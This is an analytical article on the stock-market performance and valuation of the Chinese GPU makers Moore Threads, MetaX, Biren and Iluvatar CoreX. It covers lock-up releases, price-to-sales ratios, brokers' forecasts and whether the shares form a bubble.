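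### The shares since their first day

Prices in the table are in yuan for Moore Threads and MetaX and in Hong Kong dollars for Biren and Iluvatar CoreX.

| Company | First close | Highest price | Autumn 2026 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | 600.50 (5 Dec 2025) | 941.08 (11 Dec 2025) | 415.48 (7 Sept) | 285.05 (7 Dec) |
| MetaX | 829.90 (17 Dec 2025) | over 900 (July 2026) | 546.50 (17 Sept) | about 390 (27 Nov) |
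| Biren | 34.46 (2 Jan 2026) | 70.75 (25 June) | 22.56 (26 Oct) | 14.08 (25 Nov) |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 156.80 (8 Jan 2026) | – | – | 50.40 (24 Nov) |

The latest prices for Biren and Iluvatar CoreX are from the middle of a trading day. MetaX's is calculated from the value that 第一财经's *12月解禁4771亿元* (2026) gives for a block of its shares. Iluvatar CoreX's two prices are comparable only if the company has not split its shares since January.

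Moore Threads peaked on its fifth trading day, when its market value reached 442 billion yuan. That evening the company warned investors about overheated sentiment, and the shares fell about 13% the next day. In August 2026 Dina reported that the shares had risen more than 420% since the debut, but that gain is measured from the offer price, at which very few people were able to buy. Anyone who bought at the first day's close had made almost nothing by then.

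Biren's shares doubled between January and June, then lost four-fifths of their value in five months. Investors who paid HK$46.20 in its July share sale had lost 51% by 26 October, based on the closing price in 中国经济网's *壁仞科技港股跌4.8% 共募167亿港元市值4个月蒸发1316亿* (2026). By 25 November they had lost 70%, and investors who had paid HK$19.60 in the IPO were also losing money. The July sale was a good deal for Biren, which raised the money while its shares were expensive.

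### Do they follow American technology shares?

US technology shares fell sharply on Friday 20 November, after the Shanghai and Hong Kong markets had closed for the weekend. The Hong Kong chipmakers were already falling on the morning of 19 November, when Iluvatar CoreX was down 17.8% and Biren 5.5%, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股GPU概念走弱 天数智芯跌近18%* (2026).

The worst days came the following week. Biren was down almost 10% on the afternoon of 24 November, before New York opened. Nvidia then fell nearly 6%, and by early afternoon on 25 November Biren had dropped another 18.7% and Iluvatar CoreX 17.5% (东方财富网, *港股国产GPU股跌幅扩大 壁仞科技和天数智芯双双跌近18%*, 2026). Biren had lost about a quarter of its value in two days. Nvidia's fall probably made investors more nervous, but it was too small and came too late to explain the whole drop.

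Nvidia fell 3.4% on 14 September as investors worried about a slowdown in AI spending, but the next day Moore Threads, MetaX, Enflame, Cambricon, Biren and Iluvatar CoreX were all up 2% to 7% during trading. 郑 (2026), in *多只A股AI芯片公司股价走高*, linked the rise to a new five-year plan for the electronics industry that promised a large increase in computing power. Nvidia's Chinese competitors can benefit when export controls hurt it, but falling demand for AI can hurt them too.

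### The fall of 7 September

Moore Threads' shares fell by the 20% daily limit on 7 September, closing at 415.48 yuan. That day, institutions became free to sell 25.8 million shares they had agreed to hold for nine months after the IPO. Yicai Global calculated that the institutions still had a paper profit of 264% at the closing price.

The release of restricted MetaX shares amounted to only 5.5% of the company but increased the number of tradable shares by 85%, according to *沐曦股份迎限售股解禁压力测试，盘中一度涨超5%* (郑, 2026). At the previous close of about 519 yuan, the 30 million shares already on the market were worth 15.7 billion yuan, while the whole company was valued at 244 billion. A fairly small group of enthusiastic buyers could therefore support a very large market value.

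The economist Edward Miller described this effect in 1977. When investors disagree about a company and cannot easily bet against it, the most optimistic ones own the shares and set the price. If more shares come onto the market, sellers have to find less optimistic buyers, and the price falls even if nobody has changed their mind about the company.

Investors had known the release date for months and could have sold earlier, but many apparently waited, hoping that others would too. The daily limit then stopped the price from falling far enough to attract buyers for all the shares on offer. The next morning it fell as low as 371.17 yuan.

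Moore Threads responded that its business was still improving. In *大跌20%，国产算力被错杀了*, 董 (2026) called the release of locked-up shares only the trigger and attributed the fall to the high valuation of a company that was not yet profitable. MetaX fell 9.7% the same day and Iluvatar CoreX 11.4%, though neither had shares coming out of lock-up. Cambricon, which was already substantially profitable, rose 1.9%. These differences support 董's explanation, since extra supply of Moore Threads' shares would not by itself make MetaX less valuable.

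### The December release

The second release, on 7 December, was about seven times as large.

| Date | Company | Shares released | Part of the company | Holders | Price that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | Moore Threads | 25.8 million | 5.5% | IPO institutions | −20% |
| 17 September | MetaX | 14.0 million | 3.5% | IPO institutions | +14% |
| 7 December | Moore Threads | 185.9 million | 39.6% | Pre-IPO and strategic investors | +5% |
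| 17 December | MetaX | 10.9 million | 2.7% | Pre-IPO and strategic investors | Still to come |

The Moore Threads shares released from lock-up in December belonged to 38 pre-IPO shareholders and nine strategic investors, according to 第一财经's *摩尔线程：1.86亿股限售股将于12月7日上市流通* (2026). The release raised the tradable portion of the company from 12% to 51%. One early investor had put in about 1.9 million yuan in 2020, or 0.11 yuan for each share it still holds. Its stake was worth 4.6 billion yuan at the previous Friday's close, so it could sell far below that price and still make a very large profit.

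Yet Moore Threads' shares recovered from a low of 249.23 yuan and closed higher. The evening before, the company had announced that it had delivered 20,000 S5000 cards for a single cluster, its largest such delivery, but cautioned that new orders were uncertain. Several state-backed shareholders had also commented on their plans. A China Mobile fund said it had no plans to sell for the time being, and others said they would keep their shares and that any later sale would be orderly, 证券时报 reported. Reporters obtained these statements through Moore Threads, and none of them legally prevents a sale.

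Moore Threads also plans to spend between 500 million and 1 billion yuan buying back shares for staff, partly with a bank loan. At 285 yuan a share, even 1 billion yuan would buy about 3.5 million shares, less than 2% of those released. The buyback may reassure investors, but it is too small to absorb heavy selling. It is also an odd use of borrowed money for a company whose operations used 3.3 billion yuan of cash in nine months.

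Some of the newly released shares were probably sold. Investors traded 9.9 billion yuan of the stock, the most since 12 December 2025, according to 金融界's *超500亿元限售股解禁日，688795成交额创近一年新高！* (2026). That is about 36 million shares. Buyers in Shanghai have to wait until the next day to resell, so each share can normally be sold only once a day. If no newly released shares had been sold, two-thirds of the 55 million older tradable shares would have had to be sold in one day, compared with about 14% on the previous trading day.

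Releases don't always push the price down. MetaX also rose on its release day in September, even though five institutions sold a net total of more than 2 billion yuan of its stock, according to 东方财富网's *解禁日股价暴涨 沐曦股份遭5家机构净卖出逾20亿* (2026). But MetaX had fallen by a third in the first two weeks of that month, and Moore Threads fell by about a third between its two releases. Investors seem to have learned from 7 September and sold in advance.

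Almost half of Moore Threads' shares remain restricted. 卜 calculated that founder Zhang Jianzhong and his associates hold more than 30% of the company. As the controlling shareholder, Zhang must normally wait until December 2028 to sell.

### Price compared with sales

Investors often value fast-growing companies with little profit by their sales:

price-to-sales ratio = share price × number of shares ÷ revenue over twelve months

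Moore Threads has about 470 million shares. At the first-day close of 600.50 yuan, the company was worth 282 billion yuan, or 187 times its 2025 revenue of 1.505 billion. The latest full-year revenue figure available to buyers that day was 438 million yuan for 2024, which gives a ratio of 644. On 7 September 2026 the company was worth 195 billion yuan, or 77 times its revenue of 2.54 billion for the year to June. By 7 December the ratio had fallen to 33.

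| Company | 5 December 2025 | 7 September 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | 187 | 77 | 33 |
| Cambricon | about 90 | about 63 | 44–52 |
| Nvidia | about 21 | about 12 | – |

The first column uses revenue for 2025, or for the year to January 2026 in Nvidia's case. Nvidia's September figure uses its market value a week later, US$5.08 trillion, and assumes that sales continued at the latest quarter's pace and that about 55% of revenue was profit.

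Revenue growth reduced Moore Threads' price-to-sales ratio more than the falling share price did. The price roughly halved over the year, while annual revenue rose to 2.7 times its earlier level. Moore Threads now costs less per yuan of sales than Cambricon, which makes sense because Cambricon keeps 39% of its revenue as profit and Moore Threads only about 1%. But Cambricon is a poor guide to a reasonable price, because its market value of 500 to 600 billion yuan is more than 100 times its annual profit at this year's pace, compared with about 21 times for Nvidia in September.

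### What would Moore Threads have to earn?

A large, established technology company might trade at 25 times its annual profit. At that multiple,

revenue needed = market value ÷ (25 × net profit margin)

The table applies this to Moore Threads, with all amounts in billions of yuan. A 40% margin is close to Cambricon's.

| Date | Market value | 15% margin | 25% margin | 40% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
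| 5 December 2025 | 282 | 75 | 45 | 28 |
| 7 September 2026 | 195 | 52 | 31 | 20 |
| 7 December 2026 | 134 | 36 | 21 | 13 |

At a 25% margin, the company would already need annual revenue of 21 billion yuan to justify its December value, more than five times the latest annual figure of 4.01 billion. An investor who waits five years and wants a return of 10% a year needs the company to be worth 61% more by then, which raises the required revenue by the same proportion, to about 35 billion yuan.

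To get there, Moore Threads would have to grow by 54% a year for five years. A buyer on 7 September needed growth of 82% a year, and a buyer at the first day's close needed 117%. The company has grown faster than 117% a year so far, but growth usually slows as a company gets larger. Selling new shares, as it plans to do in Hong Kong, would raise the target further unless the money earned a good return.

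### Two opposite forecasts

The Chinese broker Guotai Haitong expects the company to grow quickly. On 5 December, two days before the large release, it forecast revenue of 12.3 billion yuan in 2027 and 30 billion in 2028, with a profit of 9.1 billion in 2028. Its target price of 663 yuan is 100 times its forecast for 2027 profit per share. If the 2028 forecast is right, the shares are cheap even without such a high multiple, since they cost only 15 times that year's profit.

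But Moore Threads would have to sell far more cards to meet the 2028 forecast. IDC counted 56,000 of its cards in the first half of 2026, or 2.8% of the Chinese market, and its cloud business earned about 30,000 yuan for each. At that price, the company would have to sell about a million cards a year to reach 30 billion yuan of revenue. That is more than a fifth of the AI cards IDC expects all suppliers to ship in China in 2026. More powerful cards could sell for more, so the company might need to sell fewer.

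Morningstar, an American investment research company, began covering the Chinese chip designers on 3 December and called their shares "grossly overvalued". Its report *Moore Threads Technology Co Ltd Ordinary Shares* forecasts that Moore Threads will have 6% of Chinese shipments by 2027 and then stop gaining share. Morningstar expects competition from Huawei, Cambricon and the internet companies' own chips to limit Moore Threads' sales. From 2030 to 2035 it expects the chipmaker's shipments to grow by 8% a year, about half as fast as the market.

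In *Cambricon Technologies Corp Ltd Class A Analysis*, Morningstar expects Cambricon's revenue to grow by an average of 89% a year until 2028, to about 44 billion yuan. If Cambricon keeps its present margin, its shares now trade at about 29 to 35 times its 2028 profit. That is a high price for a company whose sales volume Morningstar expects to grow by only 8% a year in the early 2030s.

Guotai Haitong has more to gain from a rising share price than Morningstar does. Brokers like Guotai Haitong earn commissions when clients trade and fees when companies sell shares. CITIC Securities, not Guotai Haitong, sponsored Moore Threads' IPO, but the Hong Kong sale will need banks too. Morningstar sells research and manages investments for fees, and a striking verdict can attract subscribers. Its forecast also fits the supply of chips better than Guotai Haitong's.

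### How good is the evidence for higher prices?

The best argument for the high share prices is that customers want more chips than the companies can make. Finished products made up only 85 million yuan of Cambricon's 8.2 billion yuan inventory at the end of June, according to 董, so the company was selling chips almost as fast as it could make them. He expects shipments to speed up and valuations to recover in 2027 and 2028. His article comes from an investment app run by the news site Huxiu, whose business depends on investors' interest in shares.

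The scarcity of AI chip stocks has also helped support share prices. Mainland investors can't freely buy Nvidia, and a year ago they had few Chinese AI chipmakers to choose from. Each new listing reduces that scarcity. Enflame joined the Shanghai market four days after Moore Threads' shares fell in September, and Kunlunxin and T-Head may soon give investors in Hong Kong two larger alternatives.

Supporters also point to foreign buyers. At the end of September, Morgan Stanley, UBS, Goldman Sachs and JP Morgan were among the ten largest holders of Moore Threads' tradable shares. Together they held 2.3 million shares, about 4% of the tradable shares but only 0.5% of the company. Banks often buy shares to cover contracts they have sold to clients, so these holdings don't necessarily mean that the banks' analysts considered the price fair. Several of the other large holders were index funds, which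 have to buy the shares in their index at any price.

### Is it a bubble?

In a bubble, people buy mainly because they expect to sell at a higher price. Moore Threads shares looked like a bubble in December 2025. In the four trading days after their debut, they rose 57%, adding 160 billion yuan to the company's market value, without any news that could have made the business worth that much more.

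Small investors probably had less effect on the later prices than the number of IPO applicants suggests. About 4.8 million accounts applied for shares, but Moore Threads had only 40,770 shareholders at the end of September. Individuals can trade on the STAR Market only if they have at least 500,000 yuan in their accounts and two years of trading experience, and the minimum order costs 57,000 yuan at a share price of 285 yuan.

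The small number of tradable shares may matter more. In late November and early December, MetaX was the most expensive of these three companies and had the smallest proportion of its stock on the market.

| Company and date | Market value | Price-to-sales ratio | Tradable part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaX, 27 November | 156bn yuan | 48 | 8% |
| Moore Threads, 4 December | 128bn yuan | 32 | 12% |
| Biren, 25 November | 33bn yuan | 15 | up to 55% |

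Biren's figures use the share count in 壁仞科技's *股份發行人證券變動的月報表2026年11月* (2026) and revenue for the year to June. The order matches what Miller's theory predicts, but three companies are too few to prove it. MetaX also has the best recent results of the three, and investors in Hong Kong often pay less than those in Shanghai for shares in the same company. In early September, Yicai's rating service gave MetaX its top mark for growth but still valued the company below its market price.

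Moore Threads' December release will be a better test of whether a shortage of tradable shares is supporting the price. The number of tradable shares has just increased more than fourfold, while the business has not changed from the week before. If the price holds for several months as early investors sell, the shortage was no longer supporting it.

Policy is a separate risk. If Beijing let in the Nvidia H200s waiting in Hong Kong, investors might cut their forecasts for every Chinese chip designer at once.

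The share prices are hardest to justify when the companies are considered together. Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Cambricon were worth a combined 870 billion yuan or so at their latest prices. To justify that value at 25 times profit and a 25% profit margin, they would need 140 billion yuan of annual revenue, almost seven times their current total. At Cambricon's 2025 average of 56,000 yuan a card, they would have to sell 2.5 million cards a year. DIGITIMES expects all Chinese designers together to ship 2.1 million high-end accelerators in 2026, more than half of them from Huawei. One or two of the four companies could grow enough to justify their current values. All four could do so only if Chinese factories made far more chips or customers paid much more for each one.
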